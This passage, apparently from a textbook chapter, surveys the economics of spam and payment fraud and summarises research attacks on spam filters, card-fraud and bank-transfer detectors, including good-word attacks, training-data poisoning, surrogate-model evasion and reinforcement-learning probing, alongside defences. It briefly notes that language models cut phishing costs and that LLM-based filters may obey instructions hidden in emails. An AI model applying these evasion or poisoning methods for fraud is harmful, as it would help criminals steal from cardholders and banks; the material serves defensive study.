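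Defenders also made spamming harder by sharing lists of addresses that send spam. Of the workers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list. Of those listed only after they received their orders, half were listed within an hour and a half. Mail servers that used the list could then refuse everything a listed machine sent. Storm's operators had to replace these machines, and they did so by sending spam that infected new ones. In two campaigns that disguised the infecting program as software for viewing electronic postcards, 541 people ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted. Scaled up in the same way, this comes to between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

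### A bank as the weakest link

A spammer who gets an email past the filter still has to turn a click into money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything this requires. They collected nearly a billion links that spammers advertised between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders.

One of the orders shows how many parties a sale involved. A botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a shop that was hosted in Brazil and belonged to a sales programme based in Russia. The payment page was on a server in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and a supplier in India posted the goods, which arrived ten days later. The programme arranged the shop, payment and delivery, while the spammer only brought in the customer, usually for a commission of 30% to 50%.

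Spammers could rent botnets and buy new web addresses in bulk, but few banks would take payments for the goods they advertised. Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that spam advertised. One Azerbaijani bank took the payments for over 60% of the orders the researchers placed themselves. In the formula, a better filter lowers p, but the spammer can raise it again with a new disguise. If the bank closes the advertised shop's account, y drops to almost zero for every message, however well disguised, until the shop finds another bank. The card networks could fine or expel banks that served such shops, but Levchenko and colleagues concluded that any pressure the networks applied was not enough to stop the trade.

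Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used studies of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in around $200 million a year worldwide. They put the cost to American firms and consumers alone at almost $20 billion, or about $100 for each dollar of that revenue. The damage an attack causes is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker would spend on it, and operators can sensibly spend far more on stopping spam than spammers could earn by getting through.

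These figures are dated because they reflect the prices and customers of the trade in pills, fake watches and pirated software around 2010, and filters have changed since then. Attackers also no longer need to develop their own ways to evade detection. By 2018, according to Bursztein, underground services would test a malicious file against all the antivirus products on the market, or repackage it with a warranty that no product would detect it. Criminals without technical skill could then buy evasion at a known price and compare that price with the expected gain.

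### Why fraud totals do not measure evasion

Official statistics cover far larger sums than the spam studies. UK Finance, which represents British banks, publishes yearly totals of payment fraud, as do the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority for their region. The FBI adds up the losses that victims of internet crime report to it. None of these totals measures how much attackers gain by defeating models.

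A bank's model might approve three fraudulent payments of $300 each. In the first, a thief buys a phone with a stolen card, and the purchase happens to resemble the owner's usual shopping. In the second, a thief tries to spend $900, is refused, and lowers the amount until a payment goes through. In the third, a caller pretending to be from the bank persuades a customer to send the money herself. All three payments count as fraud losses, but only the second thief changed an input to get a different decision. To separate the cases, an investigator would have to know what the thief would have done without the model, and the record of a completed payment does not contain that information.

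Ransom payments have the same problem. An intruder who extorts money from a company collects the same ransom whether they disguised network traffic to avoid a detector or logged in with a stolen password that no detector examined.

Loss totals are also hard to use for the other terms of the formula. They leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a pass rate. They also record what victims lose, which is more than attackers earn if, for example, a thief has to sell a $300 phone for $150. Research on the criminals themselves has a different bias. Levchenko and colleagues cite Herley and Florêncio's economic argument that researchers studying underground markets confuse claimed losses with true ones, and that few people in those markets, least of all spammers, are likely to make much money.

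### How attackers follow the money

If profit drives attacks, they should increase when they earn more and move elsewhere when a defence makes them unprofitable. Bursztein describes an increase of this kind at Google. Mining bitcoin means earning new coins by doing large amounts of computation, and renting Google's computers for this normally costs more than the coins are worth, so it is profitable only for someone who avoids the bill. When the price of bitcoin rose past $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of people trying to mine without paying, by abusing free trial offers, using stolen cards, and taking over real customers' accounts. Thousands of people watched online tutorials on how to mine on Google's service, so the attack took little specialist skill.

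Bursztein gives no counts of attacks before and after, so the case cannot show how strongly attackers respond to a given rise in price. The timing and choice of target still fit the profit formula well. Google limited the damage with anomaly detection, since a computer's pattern of resource use changes greatly when it starts mining. To mimic an ordinary customer, a miner would have had to mine less, and so earn less.

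Payment cards are the standard example of attackers switching targets when a defence improves. Thieves could copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in shops. Chips made copying much harder, but they don't protect online purchases, which need only the card's details. After banks introduced chips, fraud shifted from shops towards online payments. Some of the increase in online fraud would have happened anyway, because honest customers were also moving online.

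Displacement makes a defence less valuable than it looks to the operator who installs it. Suppose a thief earns $500 a week using copied cards in shops and could earn $400 online. If chips reduce the shop earnings to $100, the thief moves online and loses only $100 a week. Fraud in shops falls by at least 80%, so a bank that measured only that would conclude that it had solved most of the problem.

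### The price of one more attempt

Probing costs money too, and the total depends on the price of each query as well as the number of queries. Lowd and Meek's method needed a median of 261,000 test emails against one type of spam filter. At the 2008 price of spam delivery, $80 per million emails, that many would cost about $21. If a card thief needed as many attempts, and each used up a stolen card number bought for $10 (an invented price), the total would be $2.6 million.

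Operators can raise this price. If an email provider closed each test account after 100 messages and new accounts cost 50 cents each (again an invented price), the same attack would need 2,610 accounts and cost over $1,300. Bursztein recommends such limits but reports that their widespread use has been a major cause of the black markets where attackers buy accounts and internet addresses. How much a limit on probing adds to the cost of an attack therefore depends on how cheaply those markets can supply new identities.

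Attacks also take human effort, which research papers usually leave out. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing web pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first.

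The contest did not record how many hours each team worked, and a late entry may only mean a late start. Still, the reversed order suggests that a team can use fewer queries by spending more time thinking. Suppose the winners worked 40 hours and the third-placed team 10, at $50 an hour. The winners would have spent $1,500 more on labour to save 288 queries, or about $5.20 per query. At that rate, an attacker would do better to copy the third-placed team if queries are free, but the winners if each failed attempt loses a $10 card. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that estimates of an attack's cost should include human work as well as queries and computation.

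### What cheaper writing does to the calculation

Language models can change this calculation by replacing some of that human work. In 2008, Storm's worker bots already filled in templates to build a different message for each address, so that filters could not simply look for copies. But templates could not cheaply produce a message written for one particular reader.

Suppose a fraudster writes personal emails to company accountants, asking them to pay a false invoice. Each email takes 15 minutes at $12 an hour, so it costs $3. Half get past the filter, and 1 in 500 of those brings in $1,000, which averages $2 per email that arrives, or $1 per email sent. The fraudster loses $2 per email sent and would lose money even without a filter. Now suppose a language model cuts the cost of each email to 10 cents. The fraudster then makes 90 cents per email, and the filter must catch more than 95%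 of them to make the fraud unprofitable.

These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how much of the work is writing. A fraudster who sends ten times as many emails may get ten times as many replies, but must then answer them convincingly, find bank accounts to receive the money, and move it on before the victim notices. If those steps cost $600 per successful fraud, the yield of each email that arrives falls from $2 to 80 cents, and the break-even pass rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. The yield would fall further if accountants who receive many such emails started to phone the supplier before paying.

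## Laboratory attacks on spam filters

Researchers can measure in a laboratory how much a disguise helps spam get past a filter. They train a filter on stored email, alter some of the messages and count how many classifications change. Most of the early tests used naive Bayes filters, which were the most popular kind at the time.

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up words

Suppose a filter has counted how often five words occur in past mail, and an email arrives that contains all five. The figures are invented.

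| Word | Per 1,000 spam emails | Per 1,000 legitimate emails | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 64 | 2 | 32 | +5 |
| cheap | 80 | 10 | 8 | +3 |
| order | 100 | 50 | 2 | +1 |
| today | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| thanks | 50 | 200 | 1/4 | −2 |

The weight is the ratio's logarithm to base 2, so a word that is eight times as common in spam gets +3, because 2³ = 8. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. The five weights add up to 7, which means that this combination of words is 2⁷, or 128, times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail. In general,

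score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

where the first term allows for how common spam is overall. It is zero here if half of all mail is spam.

If the operator sends every email that scores 3 or more to the junk folder, the filter catches this one. If the spammer then adds "meeting" (weight −3) and "attached" (weight −2), the score falls to 2 and the email reaches the inbox with its offer of cheap pills unchanged. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. The word "meeting" lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the email contains, although a person would find the offer of pills no less suspicious with that word below it.

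### Finding the innocent words

The spammer still has to know which words have negative weights. The programmer Paul Graham, who popularised these filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find out, because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and terms from their work, which differ for every recipient.

In 2004, John Graham-Cumming tested whether adding words to spam could get it past POPFile, a filter that learns from one user's mail. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words got only 0.04% of spam messages delivered. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a hidden remote image that revealed whether the message had got through. He trained another filter on the results and found a small set of words that got spam past POPFile.

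The words that Graham-Cumming's filter treated as signs of legitimate mail included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the test, one contributor guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. The contributor's own filter did not treat the words as innocent, so a spammer would have to repeat the search for each recipient. A list of a million people would require 10 billion test messages. At the 2008 delivery price of $80 per million messages, these would cost $800,000, compared with $80 for sending everyone one advertisement. Blocking remote images would also stop the spammer from getting feedback on the test messages.

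In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied filters that all users share. They trained two on Hotmail messages, as in their study of probing. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

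| How the attacker chooses words | Test messages needed | Words to beat naive Bayes | Words to beat maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | 0 | Makes spam easier to catch | Makes spam easier to catch |
| Most frequent in ordinary English | 0 | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| More frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 0 | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by probing | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
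| Best words found by probing | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because spammers had already put so many of them into spam. Choosing words by comparing ordinary English with published collections of spam worked much better, since naive Bayes computes its weights in roughly the same way. The ranges reflect different sources of ordinary English. News articles gave the best word list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and an attacker with no feedback would not know which source to use.

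Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but adding nine well-chosen words was enough to get spam past it. It was vulnerable because a few of its weights were very large. Adding the single word that most strongly indicated legitimate mail lowered a message's spam score by 63% of the drop a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek also trained a version with smaller weights, which took 60% to 100% more words to beat but was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

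Lowd and Meek judged it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to find a word list that gets 10 million emails delivered. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many. A large provider's shared filter is therefore a more attractive target, although Paul Graham's argument still holds for personal filters.

A filter could search for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible paragraphs copied from the web. It could also give deliberately inconsistent answers to foil attackers who probe it with test messages, but an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Frequent retraining was the only remedy found to be effective. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included spam altered by the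 attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

Retraining works because it turns the added words into evidence of spam. If those words are also common in ordinary mail, the filter junks more legitimate messages. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. In one test, the filter's precision fell from 84% to 67%, so a third of the mail it junked was legitimate.

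Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), turned this side effect into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. Their attacker sends emails filled with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter on them, so the attacker does not need to falsify any labels. Before an adjustment for rarely seen words, SpamBayes scores a word as

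share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and "scaffolding" occurs in five of the legitimate ones and no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 attack emails, the word occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.95. The score of a common word changes less. If "meeting" occurs in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam, its score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly through rare words, and a typical email contains many of them.

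In the experiment, 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training mail. When they contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, the filter misjudged 36% of legitimate messages. A standard English dictionary did less harm, because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email. An attacker can use either list without knowing anything about the victim's mail. The attack emails are few but very large, which makes the attack easier to notice. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail.

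An attacker who knows more can target a single email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that wants a customer's spam filter to block a competitor's bid. The company sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees, then waits for the filter to retrain. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of 12 targets out of only 20 tested, and some of those 12 were marked "unsure" rather than spam.

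Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One tests each new email before the filter learns from it, by training small filters with and without the email and comparing their errors on 50 other messages. Each email from the dictionary attacks caused at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate mail on average, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. This defence could not detect the targeted attack, because that attack affects how the filter classifies an email that has not arrived yet.

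The other defence resets the thresholds after each round of training, because poisoning should raise all scores but still leave spam scoring higher than legitimate mail. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder. But even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training mail, the filter now marked almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

Poisoning a filter so that it delivers spam was much harder in Graham-Cumming's test. He used a filter that retrained on its own classifications and sent it spam messages that each contained one invented word. Each one increased the spam total without containing any of the usual spam words, so those words seemed less typical of spam. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam emails delivered, and deleting rare words from the filter's memory would have defeated the attack. A spammer who can also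 supply labels can poison a filter more directly by supplying false ones, as with the false "not spam" reports sent to Gmail.

### Ignoring all evidence of innocence

An operator can stop good-word attacks completely by letting no word lower the score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues did this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by resetting any negative weight to zero during training. Legitimate mail still helps to set the threshold. In the five-word example, "thanks" would have a weight of 0 and the email would score 9, however many times the spammer wrote "meeting".

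The idea resembles the rule from strategic classification that a classifier should give no weight to features people can change without losing anything. Here that applies in only one direction, since a spammer loses almost nothing by adding "meeting" but may lose a sale by removing "pills". The filter therefore keeps the weight on "pills".

Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea on two public collections of email, giving the attacker full knowledge of the weights.

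| Email collection and filter | Accuracy without attack | Recall | Precision | Added words that let all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 7 |
| 2006, no negative weights | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | None work |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007, no negative weights | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | None work |

The constraint fully protects the filter against added words, but it also makes the filter less accurate. On the 2006 mail, the constrained filter missed 18% of spam without any attack, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary filter. About one in 11 of the emails it junked was legitimate, compared with one in 38 for the ordinary filter. If a pharmacist writes about a patient's pills, for example, the innocent words in the email can't offset the suspicious word "pills".

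Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss is worth accepting because the ordinary filter catches nothing under attack. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how much spam is disguised. If the ordinary filter catches 99.3% of undisguised spam and no disguised spam, the constrained filter catches more in total only when over 17% of spam is disguised. With the 2007 figures, the break-even share is about 6%. Even above these levels, the constrained filter raises more false alarms. Fleshman and colleagues suggest keeping both filters and switching to the constrained one during an attack. Spammers could still misspell or remove the incriminating words.

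### Attacks on deep-learning filters

Newer filters use neural networks, which can learn how a word's meaning changes with context instead of simply adding up words. This might make adding innocent words to spam less effective. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) compared six neural networks on three public email collections. A dense network combines all the words at once, a convolutional network (CNN) detects short patterns, and an LSTM processes the words in order and retains information about earlier ones. The fourth model adds an attention layer to the LSTM to give the most important words more weight. The last two are transformers, which relate every word to every other. One of them, DistilBERT, was trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on spam.

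The simulated attacker could see spam scores but not the model's internals. Hotoğlu and colleagues submitted single words to the LSTM filter to find those most indicative of spam, then altered these words in various ways. The table gives accuracy on the Enron collection, which combines the mail of employees at a former American energy company with spam from other sources.

| Model | No attack | Words replaced by an unknown token | Letters inserted | Synonyms | Emails written by GPT-3.5 |
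|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 96.8% | 32.2% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.1% | 97.1% | 39.5% |
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 64.4% | 96.3% | 45.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 96.6% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% | 93.8% | 71.0% |

About half the emails are spam, so guessing would be right about half the time. Unknown tokens lowered two models' accuracy almost to that level, while synonyms, which keep the message readable, had little effect. The changes that lowered accuracy most are therefore also the most likely to ruin the advertisement. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether an altered email still works as spam.

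The accuracy figures also overstate what a spammer could do, because the experiment altered legitimate emails as well as spam. This matters most in the sentence-level tests. Adding spam sentences to legitimate emails, which a spammer cannot edit, reduced the transformer's accuracy to 56%. In the realistic test, which added an innocent sentence to spam, five of the six models still scored between 91% and 98%. The CNN's result is unclear, because its listed accuracy is 59% but the accompanying discussion describes all six models as highly resistant to this attack.

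No model was the most robust against every attack. The plain transformer did well against the word and letter attacks in the table, but the attacker had chosen the words by their effect on an LSTM. When Hotoğlu and colleagues chose the words by two other methods, the LSTM with attention was the most robust, and its accuracy never fell below 90% in the word and letter tests. DistilBERT's accuracy against unknown tokens also rose, from 55% to 90%. An operator who tested only one way of choosing words could easily pick the wrong model.

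Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six models on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5. The spam was not subtle, and one sample promised a free holiday in the Maldives to anyone who clicked a link and filled in a survey. DistilBERT was clearly the best model but still misclassified 29% of the emails. The other five did worse than guessing, probably because they had learned from much older mail, in which different writing habits separated spam from legitimate messages. Their failure therefore reflects outdated training data as much as the language model's skill. The researchers used the generated emails only for testing, so the results do not show how much retraining on such mail would help.

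DistilBERT is a much smaller language model than those behind current chatbots, so its scores are poor predictors of how filters built on those larger models would perform. The larger models may also follow instructions that an attacker hides in an email.

### What a live mail service adds

These experiments all end when a filter changes its verdict on a message, but a mail service can stop the message in other ways, many of which do not depend on its wording. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed links and numbers from every email before training, so their filters could not detect links to known fraudulent sites. Nelson and colleagues used dictionary emails with nothing in the header, which records where an email came from. In a 2004 test by Wittel and Wu, 50 common words got spam past SpamBayes. Graham-Cumming mentions critics' objection that the test emails had very little header information,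 which most such filters use heavily.

A mail server can also refuse a message because of its sender's reputation, before any filter reads the text. None of the tests included limits on sending volume, which make probing harder.

User reports can end a spam campaign even when its messages get past the text filter. Suppose the filter lets through half of a spammer's messages, but by the time 5% of the campaign has been sent, enough users have complained that the provider blocks the advertised link. If the block stops everything sent later, only 2.5% of the campaign reaches an inbox, whereas a laboratory test of the text filter would record a pass rate of 50%. The spammer can change the link, but then has to buy new web addresses as well as write new text.

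Spammers can also adapt while a filter is being retrained. Lowd and Meek tested their retrained filters against words from the same lists. A real spammer could look for new words, and finding the first hundred often took fewer than 1,000 test messages. Retraining keeps working only if the operator can collect labelled examples and retrain the filter faster than the spammer can find new words.

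## Laboratory attacks on card-fraud detectors and credit-scoring models

Researchers designed most attacks on machine-learning models to work on images, which an attacker can alter even more freely than a spammer can alter an email, so they have had to redesign these attacks for payments and loan applications. A thief with a stolen card can choose little more than the amount, time and shop, and may lose the use of the card if the bank refuses the payment. A spammer, by contrast, can rewrite almost every word of an email and send thousands of test messages for very little money.

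### What a card thief can see and change

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a card payment into those the thief controls, those the thief knows but can't change, and those the thief doesn't know. Suppose a thief uses Maria's card to buy a €300 phone online. The thief chose the amount and knows which country issued the card, but doesn't know that Maria has spent an average of €40 per payment this month or that the same shop had three frauds last week. The detector may use all of these facts. If the bank refuses any payment above five times the card's average, the thief could have spent €200 safely, but can't know this. The thief therefore has less knowledge and control than an attacker who alters a photograph, who knows the value of every pixel and can change all of them.

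Someone attacking an image classifier can test many versions of an image before using one. Some methods query the model repeatedly to trace the boundary between two decisions around a single image. A card thief can't test without making a real payment, and a refusal can get the card blocked. A thief with 12 cards who finds that €150 payments go through must decide whether to keep making them or risk a card to find out whether €400 would also work. Waiting is risky too, because the bank may update its model and start refusing the €150 payments.

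An altered image usually has to look normal to a person, but bank staff never see most payments. A payment that an investigator would find absurd still succeeds if its fraud score is low enough, so the thief can choose any amount and time that work, however different they are from the original plan.

A thief who knew Maria's habits could imitate them, but a stolen card number doesn't reveal them. To learn them, the thief would have to infect her phone or computer and watch her transactions, which is much harder to do to thousands of people. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most thieves pay no attention to the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new card.

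### Imitating a bank customer's transfers

Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Milan studied what a thief could do with this better access. Their attacker has installed malware on bank customers' devices and can read the customers' past transfers and send new ones in their names. The attacks target online bank transfers rather than card payments, but the detectors use similar aggregated features.

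In an evasion study by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker trains a surrogate model on bank data, picks the least suspicious time and amount for each transfer, and submits only the transfers the surrogate classifies as legitimate. Because the attacker has the victim's history, the surrogate can compute aggregated features much as the bank does. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues turned this method into a poisoning attack.

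Suppose a victim usually sends between €300 and €600. The surrogate rejects a transfer of €2,000, so the attacker lowers the amount until the surrogate accepts it at €900, then sends the money. If the bank's detector also accepts the transfer, the bank records it as legitimate and trains the next version of the model on it. The attacker then tries a larger amount. Unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, this attack depends on the bank mislabeling fraud as legitimate.

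Paladini and colleagues simulated the attack on an Italian bank's records from 2014 and 2015. The dataset contained about 471,000 legitimate transfers and roughly 4,850 frauds. At most 627 of the frauds were real, and the researchers generated the rest. In each simulation, the attacker targeted 30 customers for two months, and the bank froze a customer's account as soon as it detected one fraud.

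They tested six detectors. Three use decision trees, which classify a transaction through a series of questions such as "is the amount above €1,000?" One is a random forest, which combines the results of many trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Another is XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The third combines a random forest with an anomaly detector. The other three detectors are a neural network and two linear classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

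The table shows the average amount stolen under three strategies, which differ in how fast the attacker raises the amounts. False alarms are the share of legitimate transfers that each detector flagged before the researchers added their defence.

| Detector | False alarms | Stolen with little knowledge | Same, with defence | Stolen with full knowledge | Same, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
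| Forest plus anomaly detector | 9.4% | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |

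An attacker with full knowledge has an exact copy of the detector and submits only transfers that the copy accepts, so the bank never catches one. Paladini and colleagues consider this hardly achievable in practice and use it to estimate the worst case. An attacker with little knowledge has an imperfect surrogate of the detector, which rejected about nine in ten of the transfers it checked. The bank's detectors accepted between 49% and 83% of those the attacker submitted. Attackers who were told which features the detector used and how often the bank retrained it did not consistently do better.

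The "little knowledge" scenario still assumes an attacker with considerable resources. The attacker doesn't know the bank's model, but trains the surrogate on about 588,000 labelled transfers made by customers of an Italian bank in 2012 and 2013. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such data would be difficult to obtain, because banks do not publish it. The attacker also needs working malware on 30 customers' devices. The thefts therefore show what a well-equipped group might take, but are little evidence of what someone who has bought a list of card numbers could take.

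It is also unclear how much of the money came from poisoning. The accepted frauds made up at most about 0.04% of the bank's records, whereas the dictionary emails made up 1% of SpamBayes's training mail. An accepted fraud also enters the victim's history, from which the detector computes aggregated features. If a customer who usually sends €500 appears to have sent €900, a €1,200 transfer looks less unusual even if the model has not been retrained. Every simulation included retraining, so the results don't separate this effect from poisoning.

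Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference except when an attacker with full knowledge targeted the neural network. In that case, weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses, to between €729,000 and €914,000. Frequent retraining was the best remedy Lowd and Meek found for spam filters, but they retrained on correctly labelled messages. If a bank retrains its detector on frauds it has mistaken for legitimate transfers, retraining more often may teach the detector those mistakes sooner.

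### A defence based on what the thief can't imitate

A thief can copy the usual amount and time of a customer's transfers, but has to send the money to an account the thief controls and may connect to the bank from a different device. Paladini and colleagues used these differences to design a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. They took real transfers, kept the amount and time, and changed details such as the receiving account and the internet connection. They labelled the altered transfers as fraud, added the ones the detector missed to its training data, and retrained it.

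The defence worked mainly by catching the first fraudulent transfer, after which the bank froze the account. Against an attacker with little knowledge, XGBoost stopped the attack almost completely. But if the first transfer got through, the amounts stolen often grew as quickly as before. The forest with an anomaly detector gained little from the defence, and under one strategy losses were 32% higher with the defence than without it.

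The defended detectors also raised between 13% and 83% more false alarms. A bank that flagged 5,000 out of every 100,000 legitimate transfers would flag between 670 and 4,100 more. It would have to weigh the cost of these false alarms against the thefts prevented, which the experiment can't do because it assumes that an attack is under way. The test also favours the defence, which the researchers designed against this kind of attacker. A thief who hijacked a transfer on the customer's own device, for example, would not need a new connection.

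Two standard defences worked no better than no defence. One looked for outliers in the training data, but the attacker had chosen transfers that resembled the victim's ordinary ones. The other was the adversarial training normally used for images, which makes small calculated changes to the features. A real transfer changes several aggregated features together, so these artificial examples did not resemble the frauds the bank received.

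### Learning from accepted and refused payments

Lunghi and colleagues gave their simulated thief no access to customers' devices and no training data. The thief makes a payment, learns whether the detector accepted it, and moves on to another card. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the payment features that the thief controls. It receives a reward of 1 for each accepted payment and 0 for each refused one, and gradually makes more payments like those that were accepted.

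FRAUD-RLA was compared with mimicry attacks, which use a sample of mostly genuine payments to estimate how their features usually vary, then generate new payments that follow the same pattern. Needing this sample makes mimicry harder to carry out than FRAUD-RLA, but a thousand payments were enough, and a larger sample brought no significant improvement.

The table shows the share of payments accepted on data from a simulator of customers and terminals (the points where shops receive payments). The FRAUD-RLA figures are averages over 4,000 attempts, and the mimicry figures are for the best of several versions.

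| What the thief can set | Mimicry against forest | FRAUD-RLA against forest | Mimicry against neural network | FRAUD-RLA against neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 86% | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| All except the terminal's history | 57% | 53% | 60% | 91% |
| All except the customer's history | 66% | 74% | 75% | 92% |
| Neither history | 26% | 28% | 33% | 97% |

The first row is unrealistic because no thief can choose Maria's average spending. In the last row, where the thief sets only the payment's own features, mimicry was far less effective against both detectors. Aggregated features therefore give substantial protection against a thief who copies ordinary payments.

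They also protected the random forest against FRAUD-RLA, but not the neural network. The forest missed 18% of the unaltered frauds in the test data, and the neural network missed 19%. After thousands of attempts, FRAUD-RLA had raised the pass rate by about 10 percentage points against the forest and by almost 80 against the neural network. It also succeeded quickly against the neural network, which accepted about 80% of the first 300 payments.

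These results depend on conditions that real thieves would not have. Lunghi and colleagues balanced all their datasets, so half of the payments were fraudulent. They argue that the balance does not directly affect their attack, but it does affect how strict the detector can be. The forest's recall of 82% and precision of 95% on balanced data imply that it refused about 4.3% of genuine payments. If a bank had 200 frauds among 100,000 payments, the same forest would refuse about 164 frauds and 4,300 genuine payments. A bank that could not accept so many false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and more frauds would get through even without an attack.

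The detector also never changed during the 4,000 attempts, although the researchers' description of the problem includes regular updates, which could stop a successful pattern from working. An operator who noticed a run of similar frauds could add a rule against them within hours.

The thief may also lose a card each time the detector refuses a payment. At a pass rate of 28%, the forest refuses 2,880 of 4,000 payments, so the thief could lose $28,800 worth of cards, at a hypothetical $10 each, to gain a modest advantage. Against the neural network, the thief would lose about 60 cards, worth $600, in the first 300 attempts. A limit on attempts therefore wouldn't protect this neural network unless it took effect very early.

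The reward also counts a €5 payment and a €500 payment equally, as one success each, so training doesn't favor larger payments. A separate rule in the simulated detector rejects the most extreme values, but a thief could still pass by spending less. The experiment measures the pass rate *p* in the profit formula but not the yield *y*. If the neural network accepts 97% of payments because the program has learned to keep them small, the thief may earn less than from a few large payments that succeed less often.

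### Transferring an attack to a different model

A thief who can risk only a few failed payments may test payments on a surrogate model first. This works only if payments that get past the surrogate also get past the bank's model. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this transfer with two very different models, a logistic regression and a random forest. They used a public dataset of 284,807 card payments made in Europe over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent.

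The attack on the logistic regression used the fast gradient sign method, which was designed for images. For each feature, the method calculates whether an increase or a decrease would make the fraud look more legitimate, then moves the feature in that direction. The step is the same size for every feature. With a step of 2.2, recall fell from 92% to 56%. Larger steps had no further effect.

The random forest misclassified 34 of the 36 altered frauds that the logistic regression had missed. It missed at most about 5% of unaltered frauds, so without the attack it would probably have missed only one or two of the 36. The attack therefore transferred from one model to the other, and a bank can't assume that a thief would need to know which type of model it uses.

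But the 94% success rate covers only frauds that had already fooled the first model. The logistic regression had originally caught about 90 frauds, so the 34 successes are roughly 38% of them. A thief who tested every payment on a surrogate and submitted only those that fooled it would have a success rate closer to 94%, but would have to discard the other payments. Both models were also trained on the same dataset, which makes transfer easier than it would be with data from another bank.

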